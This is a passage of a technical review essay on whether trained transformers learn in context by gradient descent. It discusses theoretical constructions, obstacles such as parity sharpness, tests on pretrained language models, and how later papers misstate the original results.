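$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\Delta}\big( T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x) \big)^2 \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

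where $\text{as}_n$ is the average sensitivity. For parity the right-hand side is close to 1 in a wide network. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1, so even a tiny random change makes the parity network about as bad as that on long enough strings. In the language of optimisation, the solution sits in a very sharp minimum of the loss. For majority and the first bit, the bound is zero or below, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

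The theorem holds for a change of fixed size as the strings grow longer, so it doesn't show how fragile a parity network is at length 20 or 200. Hahn and Rofin tested shorter lengths by training networks on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Some runs learned parity, and the sharpness of their solutions grew steadily with length. For majority and the first bit, sharpness stayed far lower and hardly grew. In parity training at length 25, sharpness jumped just as the training error fell to zero.

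These experiments support the link between sensitivity and sharpness. They are weaker evidence that sharpness is what stops training, and Hahn and Rofin say that their theory describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. The 2026 tests by Altabaa and colleagues do point to optimisation as the problem, since their transformers failed to fit even the training data on parity.

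Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, extended the theory from sharpness to volume. They count the strings on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has none, while for majority almost all of the $2^N$ strings of length $N$ are of this kind. They prove that if a function has fewer than

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

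such strings at long lengths, where $D$ is the width, then the weights that compute it have zero volume in the space of all weights. Random initialisation will therefore almost surely miss them.

This theorem can't be a full explanation, because it also applies to the first-bit function. That function has no such strings either, so its weights have zero volume, but Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn it well in practice. Zero volume also doesn't stop training from getting close to a solution. The exact weights for one step of gradient descent have zero volume, and von Oswald and colleagues' single layer came very close to them. It could do so because the error falls as the weights approach the solution and nearby weights are nearly as good, whereas for parity on long strings, nearby weights are much worse.

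Both theories also depend on an idealised layer normalisation. Standard software adds a small constant to the variance before dividing, which limits the magnification. Kövér and colleagues prove that with any fixed constant of this kind, a transformer cannot express parity, or any other function that takes both of two possible values, with a fixed margin of confidence at every length. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out a further problem, that earlier parity networks used design choices that standard gradient training cannot use.

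### How much data a construction would need

Volume can also suggest that a solution is learnable. If a construction fixes only a few of the weights and leaves the rest free, many settings of the weights will implement it. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* to turn constructions into bounds on the number of training examples needed.

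The constructions come from C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, one program checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Researchers have shown how to translate any C-RASP program into transformer weights.

The learning method in the theorem is to draw all the weights at random, from $Q$ possible values each, until a network fits every training example. If the construction fixes $M$ weights, a random draw contains it with probability at least $Q^{-M}$. The resulting network then has an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, given at least

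$$N = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big( M \log Q + 3 \log \frac{2}{\delta} \Big)$$

examples. For a fixed program, $M$ grows with the depth times the width, whereas the total number of weights grows with the depth times the square of the width.

In a network with seven layers, a width of 64 and 16 possible values per weight, the construction for the bracket program fixes about 44,000 of the 173,000 weights, even if an unspecified constant in the theorem is zero. About 12 million examples are then enough for an error below 1%. But the theorem guarantees only about a one in $10^{52{,}000}$ chance that a random draw contains the construction. It therefore shows that a practical amount of data is enough to learn such a program, but the random search it assumes is impractical. Gradient descent searches very differently, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues neither analyse it nor report experiments. They call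 their bounds preliminary.

### The gradient carries too little information

Gradient descent can move towards a good solution only if the gradient at the current weights points towards it. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the output layer of a language model removes much of the information in the gradient. They test this on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol, so the network only has to copy it.

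The output layer turns a vector of $D$ numbers into $V$ scores, one for each symbol in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi prove that $D = 2$ is enough for this language. For example, each symbol can have its own direction in the plane, and the vector can point in the direction of the right symbol. If the vector is long enough, that symbol gets almost all the probability.

Their network had $D = 576$ and 106 million weights, not counting those tied to the vocabulary. It learned the language easily with a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, but learning became harder as the vocabulary grew to 131,072. At the largest vocabulary sizes, the network did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, and it produced mostly wrong symbols.

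The proposed cause is the way the gradient travels backwards. The error on the scores is a vector $g$ with $V$ entries, but the rest of the network receives only $W^\top g$, which has $D$ entries, where $W$ is the matrix of the output layer. Any part of $g$ perpendicular to the columns of $W$ is lost. In five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the lost part was 95% to 99% as long as $g$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the part that gets through is then 14% to 31% as long as $g$.

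The loss is less serious than these percentages suggest, because the part of the gradient that disappears describes changes to the scores that the network could not make by adjusting the vector anyway. What remains is still the exact gradient for that vector. The copying experiment also changes both the vocabulary size and how often each symbol appears. All the networks trained on 41 million symbols, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times with the largest. Since each sequence contains only one distinct symbol, those 300 appearances may have come from very few sequences. The experiment clearly shows that training can fail on a language that is trivial to express, but it is weaker evidence that the compressed gradient is the reason.

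Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, isolate a missing signal more cleanly. Their network has to decide whether a particular symbol $s$, which it isn't told, occurs anywhere in a string. Its output is

$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1 ,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight. The network solves the task if nearly all the attention goes to $s$ whenever it occurs, $\beta_s = 2$ and the other output weights are zero.

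The softmax computes $\gamma_i$ from a score $\alpha_i$ for each symbol, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = \gamma_i \Big( \beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j \Big) .$$

If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol, so the attention scores receive no gradient. If the output weights are unequal but unrelated to $s$, the scores move, but not reliably towards $s$.

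Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that if training starts from uniform attention and takes one gradient step on the attention scores before training the output weights, it fails for at least one choice of $s$, however well the output weights are then trained. Training works for every $s$ if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention scores, and then continues on the output weights until they converge. In experiments with 50 symbols, accuracy reached 76% when the attention scores were trained first and 100% when the output weights were.

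Ordinary training, which updates everything together, also reached 100%. Learning happens in the right order without intervention, because the output weights start to separate while the attention is still nearly uniform. A missing signal of this kind therefore delays learning but doesn't prevent it. Something similar may explain the long flat stretches that von Oswald and colleagues saw when they trained a single linear layer. The main part of that layer's prediction depends on a product $cA$, so the gradient for $A$ is proportional to $c$ and the gradient for $c$ is proportional to $A$. Both therefore change slowly at first if they start close to zero.

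### Where training provably finds the target

Gradient-based training can reach a construction under the right conditions. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) proves this for a construction that performs several steps of gradient descent. The network is one layer of linear attention that has to output the weight vector $w^*$ that generated the examples, rather than only a prediction for one query.

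If the layer has to answer immediately, the best it can do is again one gradient step. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, this leaves a fraction

$$\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}$$

of the squared error of always answering zero. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, that is about a third.

Alternatively, the network can use chain of thought, writing out intermediate results and reading them back. After the examples, it writes an estimate $w_1$, uses it to compute $w_2$, and so on. With the hand-set weights, each new estimate takes one gradient step, so a single layer can perform $k$ steps by writing $k$ estimates.

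During training, Huang and colleagues supply the correct intermediate estimates, which they compute by running gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$. They prove that gradient flow then brings the network's weights very close to the hand-set ones. The number of written steps needs to grow only logarithmically with $d$. The trained network also works on inputs with other covariances, as long as every eigenvalue lies safely between 0 and $2/\eta$. This is expected, because gradient descent itself converges in that range.

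The intermediate estimates make the problem much easier because each one is a single gradient step away from the last, and a single linear layer can learn that step. But the training data then include the result of each step of the algorithm, so the theorem does not show that a model trained only on final answers would learn the algorithm. The proof also simplifies the problem by assuming normally distributed inputs and unlimited data, setting all irrelevant blocks of weights to zero at the start, and holding one of the relevant weights fixed.

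Writing out intermediate steps helps with parity for a related reason. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new answer depends on only two bits, the previous answer and the next input. Hahn and Rofin trained a network this way and found that its sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

Huang and colleagues also prove that training a looped network on final answers works without intermediate targets. In that network, though, the form of the layer already makes each pass a preconditioned gradient step, so training only has to find the matrix that multiplies the gradient.

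Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, prove a result for a different set of targets. A fixed "teacher" computes

$$f^*(X) = \sigma(V^* X S^*) ,$$

and a one-layer transformer learns from its outputs. The columns of $X$ are the inputs at $D$ positions. For each output position, $S^*$ averages $K$ of them, always the same ones, $V^*$ applies a linear map, and $\sigma$ is either a simple nonlinearity or no change at all. Convolutional layers with average pooling have this form.

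Gradient descent recovers both $V^*$ and $S^*$, so the theorem covers the learned weights and attention pattern as well as the outputs. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error is of order $KD^4/(\eta T)$. Convergence can be slow. Doubling the number of positions multiplies the required steps by 16 at a fixed learning rate, and by about 90 if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the theorem's limit on it.

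The proof works because the problem is highly symmetric. All weights start at zero, the inputs are normally distributed, and attention depends only on position, not content. This symmetry keeps the value matrix a multiple of $V^*$ throughout training and leaves only two numbers to learn in the attention matrix. The first gradient step also moves the value matrix towards $V^*$ before the attention changes, which is the order Han and Ghoshdastidar found necessary in their task.

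### Which conditions matter for regression?

Both theorems use data that determine the solution, but an experiment in the teacher paper does not. The researchers trained a transformer on handwritten digits to imitate the first layer of an image classifier. It learned the teacher's attention pattern for most of the image but not for patches near the top and bottom edges, which are almost always blank. Attention to blank patches hardly affects the output, so training did little to correct errors there.

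This is probably the main difficulty in in-context regression too. The prompts usually give only final answers, which several algorithms can match. Inputs confined to a subspace also leave part of the solution undetermined, as the blank patches do. More varied prompts should help, and they did when Goddard and colleagues widened the range of weight vectors in training.

The sharpness found in parity seems less likely to be the obstacle. Least squares depends on averages over the examples, so when there are many of them, changing one usually changes the prediction only slightly. But when a prompt barely determines the weights, inverting a nearly singular matrix magnifies small differences. A weak training signal seems to mainly affect precision, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

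We could tell these causes apart by starting training from the hand-set weights with a little noise added. If training returned to the construction, the solution would be stable but hard to reach from a random start. If the error jumped as soon as the noise was added, the solution would be too sharp. If the weights drifted away while the training error stayed equally low, the data would not be enough to single out the construction.

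## Do the constructions describe pretrained language models?

Much of the interest in the constructions comes from language models, where researchers have looked for gradient descent since late 2022. Shen and colleagues argue that the constructions and the regression experiments support only the existence hypothesis, that suitable weights exist for a given task. In their view, this evidence does not support the universal hypothesis, which covers any pretrained transformer and any well-defined task.

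One reason is that the regression networks were trained and tested on the same family of tasks, whereas language models are trained on text, which has no fixed format and mostly does not consist of lists of worked examples.

A regression prompt also differs from a translation prompt in containing all the information needed to estimate the function. No algorithm could work out from the translations of *maison* and *chat* that *chien* means "dog". The model must have learned the word during training, and the examples mainly indicate which task to perform. Shen and colleagues suggest that language models may use their examples in this way. If gradient descent is involved, it must be fitting something other than the map from inputs to targets that the constructions fit.

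### Looking for the hand-set weights

In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the key and query matrices have ones on part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Shen and colleagues compared this with LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and token vectors of 4,096 entries. They calculated that if the input and the target each took up 4,096 entries, more than 99.99% of the key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of the value matrix. They found far fewer LLaMA weights within a small distance of zero than the construction requires.

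But sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate all the vectors in the residual stream and adjust the weight matrices to match, the network computes the same function, but the zeros can disappear. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, for example, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The matrix on the left has three zeros among its four entries and the one on the right has none, but both project vectors onto the same line. Little in training favors the coordinates that make a proof easy to read, so the lack of zeros in LLaMA is weak evidence against the construction. A better test would use properties that rotation preserves, such as the singular values of $W_K^\top W_Q$. In the construction, all the nonzero singular values are equal. Even this test could miss the construction if it takes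 up only a small part of a layer.

Shen and colleagues also object that the construction needs a different projection matrix, $\frac{\eta}{N} I$, for each number of examples, and that this matrix becomes infinite when there are no examples. This is a problem for the linear construction but less of one for the general idea, because language models use softmax attention. A softmax head that attends evenly to $N$ examples gives each a coefficient of $1/N$ without any change to its weights.

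Shen and colleagues also compared copies of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, saved between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of training. The key, query and value matrices kept changing, but the model's accuracy on four tasks, with eight examples in the prompt, hardly changed. They conclude that many settings of the weights allow a model to learn from its prompt, so a proof about one setting is not enough. That is correct, but it isn't evidence against the claim that the model performs gradient descent, because many settings of the weights also carry out the same gradient step.

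### The order of the examples

A stronger argument uses behaviour instead of weights. If learning from a prompt is equivalent to some algorithm, then reordering the examples must change the predictions of both by the same amount. Gradient descent on the whole batch adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Language models are known to be sensitive to it. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news articles with topic labels in ten different orders, and its predictions varied much more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples. (Fine-tuning means training the model further, which changes its weights.)

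This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent on the examples, but not with methods that process them one at a time. On dataset B from the earlier constructions, the example-by-example method predicts 1 in the original order and 2 in the reverse order, while a single batch step predicts 1.5 in either order. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) make the same reply in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*.

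Shen and colleagues tested two methods that can depend on the order of the examples, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that the prompted model was still more sensitive to it. But they trained for up to 200 passes through the examples and measured sensitivity every 20 passes, and it fell as training went on. A single pass, as in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, would probably depend more on the order.

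Even a batch step inside a language model could depend on the order of the examples. In a model whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens, the vector for the third example contains information from the first two, so reordering the examples changes the data a later layer would use for its step. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the model as a whole than about what any one layer computes.

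### The claim of implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim than von Oswald or Akyürek and their colleagues. They proposed that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt. Their argument starts from the link between gradient steps and linear attention that the von Oswald construction also uses. After gradient descent with error signals $e_i$ and inputs $x_i$, a linear layer with initial weights $W_0$ turns a new vector $q$ into

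$$\Big( W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top \Big) q \;=\; W_0\, q + \sum_i e_i\, (x_i^\top q) .$$

The last term is linear attention with the errors as values. Dai and colleagues then apply the equation in reverse. After dropping the softmax from a language model's attention, they write the effect of the examples as a change in weights,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top ,$$

and call the values $W_V x_i$ "meta-gradients".

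The first sum is a gradient step because $e_i$ comes from the error of a prediction. The reverse direction drops this requirement, since $W_V x_i$ can be any linear function of the token. For example, if we flip the sign of the value matrix in the von Oswald layer, the layer predicts −1 instead of 1 on dataset A, where the correct answer is 2 and the initial guess is 0. The formula still describes the layer's output as a change in weights, but the change makes the prediction worse than the initial guess.

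The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks. They compared the prompted models with copies that they had fine-tuned by changing only the key and value matrices, taking one training step per example in the order of the prompt.

They first checked whether the prompted model got the same answers right as the fine-tuned one. On one set of sentences to label as positive or negative, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. The prompted model was right on 92% of the sentences that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. But a method with an accuracy of 92.7% must be right on at least 75% of the sentences that the original model got wrong, even if all its errors fall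 among them, so the 92% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The prompted model also correctly labelled many sentences that both the original and fine-tuned models got wrong, so the two procedures were not equivalent.

Dai and colleagues also compared how the two procedures changed the output of each attention layer. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, and about zero when they replaced the fine-tuning change with a random one. They regard these and similar results as strong evidence for their view. As further support, they added a moving average of recent values to the attention layers of a new model, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. This raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But, as they mention, researchers already knew that giving recent words extra weight helps language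 models, so the improvement doesn't depend on the analogy.

### Untrained models do as well

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled the attention outputs to length one before subtracting the original output. The subtraction therefore left part of the original output in each difference, which makes unrelated changes look similar. Two independent random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original output, score 0.25, which is higher than either reported average. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

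They then ran the same test on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from its prompt. Over five tasks, the average similarity was about 0.09 for both models, so training did not produce the similarity that this measure detects. A second measure, based on changes in the attention scores, gave a less clear result. The trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, with the trained model well ahead on some tasks but not on others. The results therefore remove most, though perhaps not all, of the support for implicit fine-tuning.

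TheMODEL's structure gives another reason to doubt the claim. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's output depends only on the layers before it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on the later layers, because the gradient passes back through them. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next word and learns only from that prediction. This raised the first similarity score from 0.10 to 0.17 and the second from 0.27 to 0.34, averaged over six tasks. The scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the variant scored higher only because its updates were larger.

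They also point out that "gradient descent" means different things in this literature. In the constructions, the transformer's layers run gradient descent on a small model, such as a linear function, whose weights exist only in the activations. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, so evidence against their claim is not necessarily evidence against the first.

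This distinction matters for the last experiment by Shen and colleagues, which compared prompting with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B. They used one to eight examples from each of four tasks, and fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer for 200 passes. They compared accuracy and each model's ten most likely words. The prompted model was usually more accurate and improved faster as the number of examples grew. Its ten most likely words also overlapped more with its own when the examples were reordered than with those of the fine-tuned models. On news topics, fine-tuning needed far more data, reaching 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

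The difference in accuracy is good evidence that prompting is not ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison of likely words is less informative, because Shen and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes also had few words in common. The comparison would therefore count even two runs of gradient descent with different settings as different algorithms. The experiment also did not test the constructions very directly. It changed one of LLaMA's value matrices, whereas the constructions fit a small model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all the possible places for such a model.

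### A weight update that always exists

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revived the idea of implicit weight updates in a form that needs no approximation and keeps the softmax. Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer for a query without the context, and $a + \delta$ its output with the context. In the simplest case, the feed-forward block that follows starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. Define

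$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2} .$$

Since $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, it follows that

$$(W + \Delta W)\, a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta) .$$

So removing the context and changing $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ gives exactly the same output. For example, if $W$ is the identity, $a = (1,0)$ and the context changes $a$ to $(1,1)$, then $\Delta W$ is zero except for a 1 in the bottom left corner. The update always has rank one, and Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change to $W$ that reproduces $W(a+\delta)$.

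The derivation doesn't rely on training, or even on attention. It works for any layer that outputs one vector without the context and another with it, provided that $a$ is not zero. Dherin and colleagues say that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, "including initialization". It therefore holds for an untrained network, and for one whose predictions get worse with every example.

For this reason, the identity is not evidence about what training produced. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that training led a model to learn from its prompt by gradient descent, and $E$ the observation that we can rewrite the effect of the context as a weight update. By Bayes' rule,

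$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} .$$

$E$ is true whatever the weights are, so $P(E \mid H)$ and $P(E \mid \text{not } H)$ both equal 1, and observing $E$ does not change the odds on $H$.

Calling the update gradient descent adds nothing either. Dherin and colleagues show that as the prompt grows by one token at a time, the changes in $W$ have the form of gradient steps. But any sequence $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ has this form, because $G_i$ is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss

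$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h} \operatorname{trace}(G_i^\top W) .$$

They make this point themselves in a remark, and say the substance of their result is that $G_i$ measures the effect of each new token on the attention output. Gradient descent in the usual sense requires a loss that measures errors on the task and that we can state before we see the updates.

The update also differs from fine-tuning in that $\Delta W$ depends on $a$ and $\delta$, and therefore on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. Computing $\Delta W$ requires first running the attention layer on the full prompt. The update thus restates the context's effect on the output without explaining how the attention layer produced it.

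The identity can still help compare networks, because the size and direction of the updates differ between them. Dherin and colleagues trained a transformer on regression and compared its implicit updates with those of stochastic gradient descent on the same examples. Both sets of updates reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This could have turned out otherwise, so it is evidence about the trained network, although the findings of Deutch and colleagues suggest that an untrained network would be a useful control. When Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which reads its input one token at a time, the updates did not converge as the prompt grew. The identity also applies to the recurrent network, so it can't explain why transformers are good at learning from a prompt.

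Two later papers extend the result to more realistic networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position and block of a transformer with standard layer normalisation. It checks the formula on a five-layer regression network and leaves language models to future work. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapts the formula to the language models Gemma 3 and Falcon. With updated weights and no prompt, these models gave almost exactly the same probabilities as the originals did with the prompt, and generated the same text.

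This test used real language models, but it checked only the arithmetic. The procedure runs the original model on the full prompt, records the output of every layer, and solves for weights that reproduce those outputs, repeating this for every new word. It therefore had to succeed, apart from rounding errors. Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many other updates would work equally well, and that in theory changing only the last layer would be enough. They chose their update because it is small and easy to interpret, so its form reflects that choice as well as the model.

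### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments add to the evidence that learning from examples in a prompt differs from ordinary fine-tuning. *IA2* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion weights until they converged, then compared their activations with those of the original models given the same examples in the prompt. The activations were not aligned. Training a model to reproduce the prompted activations before fine-tuning it brought the two sets of activations closer and gave much better results than fine-tuning alone.

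Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) report in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that models can generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information, with some exceptions. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) aims to train models so that a gradient update has the same effect as a prompt, which would be unnecessary if the two were already equivalent.

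The size of such differences depends on the set-up. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies fine-tuned for different numbers of passes, and that the models may have seen the test data during pretraining. But only a very particular form of fine-tuning would remove the differences altogether.

It is harder to test whether language models run gradient descent on a smaller internal model. One relevant finding comes from structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure after meeting it. After "the girl gave a book to the boy", people are more likely to use the same structure than to write "gave the boy a book". The effect is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb, and *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports the same pattern in language models. *Causal Interventions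 on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that learning from errors predicts this pattern, because a more surprising sentence produces a larger error and so a larger update. If a structure just stayed active for a while after use, the effect should not depend on how surprising the structure was.

Gradient descent has this property, but so does Bayesian updating. Suppose a model expects a structure with probability $p$, and this belief carries as much weight as $n$ observations. Seeing the structure once then raises the probability by

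$$\frac{1-p}{n+1} ,$$

which is larger for rarer structures. It also looks just like a gradient step with error $1-p$ and step size $1/(n+1)$. The priming results therefore favour some kind of updating in proportion to surprise, but they don't tell us which kind.

Other researchers describe the same ability without gradient descent. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open models with symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unobserved states. The best linear probes recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden states with $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction. This describes the answer more than how the models compute it. Similarly, ridge regression is the Bayesian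 answer to noisy regression, but several algorithms can compute it.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next, from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Neither kind of head has to compute an error or a gradient, so gradient descent isn't the only candidate explanation for in-context learning, though it could still occur elsewhere in the model.

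The question was still open in late 2026. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (October 2026) describes both the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts as being about "stylised models". The universal hypothesis of Shen and colleagues looks false, at least for fine-tuning the model itself and for batch gradient descent. The weaker view that some language models do something like gradient descent on some tasks could still be true, but there is little evidence for it.

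Experiments with real data suggest that a better account would have to include the prior knowledge that language models draw from variable names. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on predicting numbers in 20 scientific datasets from the variable names and examples. With five examples, the language models' median performance was better than that of three standard machine-learning methods on 19 of the datasets. With 100 examples, the two groups performed about equally, with a median $R^2$ of 0.865 for the language models and 0.846 for the standard methods.

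Gradient descent from zero cannot use a variable's name. The constructions allow a different starting guess $w_0$, which could hold prior knowledge, but they store it in the transformer's fixed weights. A language model would have to set $w_0$ for each prompt based on the variables' names, and neither of the two original constructions includes such a step.

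## Why are constructions cited as explanations of mechanism?

Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues distinguished what a transformer can compute from what training makes it compute. Some researchers who cite them do the same, but others conflate the two, occasionally within a single sentence.

### The original wording

Von Oswald and colleagues use italics in consecutive section headings to distinguish the claim that linear self-attention *can* emulate gradient descent from the claim that trained transformers *do* mimic it on linear regression tasks. They write that it is "not clear that optimization finds Transformer weights that coincide with" the construction by Akyürek and colleagues. They describe their own findings as restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems, and expect them to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

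Akyürek and colleagues divide their paper in the same way. In one section they examine which algorithms a transformer can implement, and in the next they examine what computation a trained one performs. They begin the second section by warning that the two answers may differ.

### Later summaries

Several recent papers summarize these results accurately. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits von Oswald and colleagues with showing that an attention layer "can be explicitly constructed to perform a step of gradient descent", and Bai and colleagues with results about "suitably parameterized" transformers. *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) states separately that transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression, and that trained transformers can resemble several estimators, depending on the model and the data.

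*On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) merges the two kinds of result. It correctly states that multi-layer transformers "can in principle implement" iterations of gradient descent, but then adds, "suggesting that deeper layers correspond to successive optimization steps". The addition reads as a description of trained networks, while the proofs only concern weights that someone could choose. Fu and colleagues had already found regression networks in which a single layer made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

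*Context Collapse* goes further beyond its evidence. It cites Akyürek and colleagues for the claim that transformers can simulate gradient descent, and adds that their work on in-context learning (ICL) was "cementing ICL as a real and general-purpose capability of transformer models". A proof about linear regression can't show that an ability is general-purpose. A later chapter describes the same paper much more accurately, as constructive proofs and empirical evidence that the outputs align.

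The verb used to cite a result can change how well supported the result seems. In the introduction to *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) write that the two original papers "established" that transformers can learn linear functions by implicitly implementing gradient descent, but in the related work section they use "proposed". "Established" is defensible if "can" refers only to expressivity, but a reader could easily take the sentence as a finding about trained networks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, keeps the condition "under certain constructions" for Akyürek's result, but it says Dai and colleagues "point out" that transformers implicitly fine-tune themselves, as if this were settled. *When Context Sticks* uses "arguing" for the same claim, which suits the evidence better.

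Summaries can also understate what a paper did. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, correctly reports that Akyürek and colleagues proved what a transformer can implement, but he lists both original papers among works that "do not take the training phase into account". He probably means that they contain no theory of training, which is true. Read literally, the remark leaves out the training experiments of von Oswald and colleagues.

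These examples don't show how common either kind of summary is. To find out, we would need to count them in a defined sample of papers, with a rule for classifying ambiguous sentences. A related count suggests that many cases would be hard to classify. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of whether language models can replace specialised ones, Rezaee (2026) checked whether 43 studies used measurements that tested the property they claimed. Rezaee rated 15 studies "low risk", 4 "high risk" and 24 "unclear".

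### Whose weights did training find?

Hill and colleagues, whose experiments count against the idea that transformers run least squares, appear to attach a result to the wrong construction when they summarize the earlier literature. They first say that Akyürek and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer could in principle implement gradient descent. They call this a "necessary theoretical underpinning" for the idea that transformers learn to do so, which is the right logical role for a construction. The apparent error is in their next sentence, which says that von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers without feed-forward layers "do learn a set of weights similar to the handcrafted ones" of Akyürek and colleagues.

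Von Oswald and colleagues compared the trained weights with the construction in their own Proposition 1, not with Akyürek's, which they doubted that training finds. The claim also can't be literally true, because Akyürek's construction does its multiplications in the feed-forward blocks, and a network without those blocks can't contain the weights. The word "simplified" also suggests a mix-up, since it fits von Oswald's linear attention much better than Akyürek's standard decoder.

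The slip doesn't affect Hill and colleagues' own experiments, which test trained networks directly. But it strengthens the position they argue against, because it combines a proof about a nearly standard transformer with a training result from a much simpler one.

*Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) seems to contain a similar slip. It states that transformers trained by gradient flow provably learn linear models in context, and cites GTLV22 for this. The initials and year fit Garg, Tsipras, Liang and Valiant (2022), whose paper reports experiments and does not prove this. The description matches the theorem by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett.

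### How the conditions go missing

Nobody seems to have studied why this happens, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Paper titles may be one cause. Von Oswald and colleagues use *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* both as their paper's title and as the name of its Hypothesis 1, a conjecture about transformers trained on auto-regressive tasks in general. Someone who sees only the title in a list of references could easily mistake the hypothesis for a result.

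Abstracts also leave out qualifications. Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that a transformer block with a feed-forward layer "achieves nonlinear ICL by implementing one step of gradient descent", but the corresponding theorem establishes only that "there exists" a block with low error. They also show that the weights they constructed are approximately optimal, which supports the claim better than existence alone, but training may not produce those weights.

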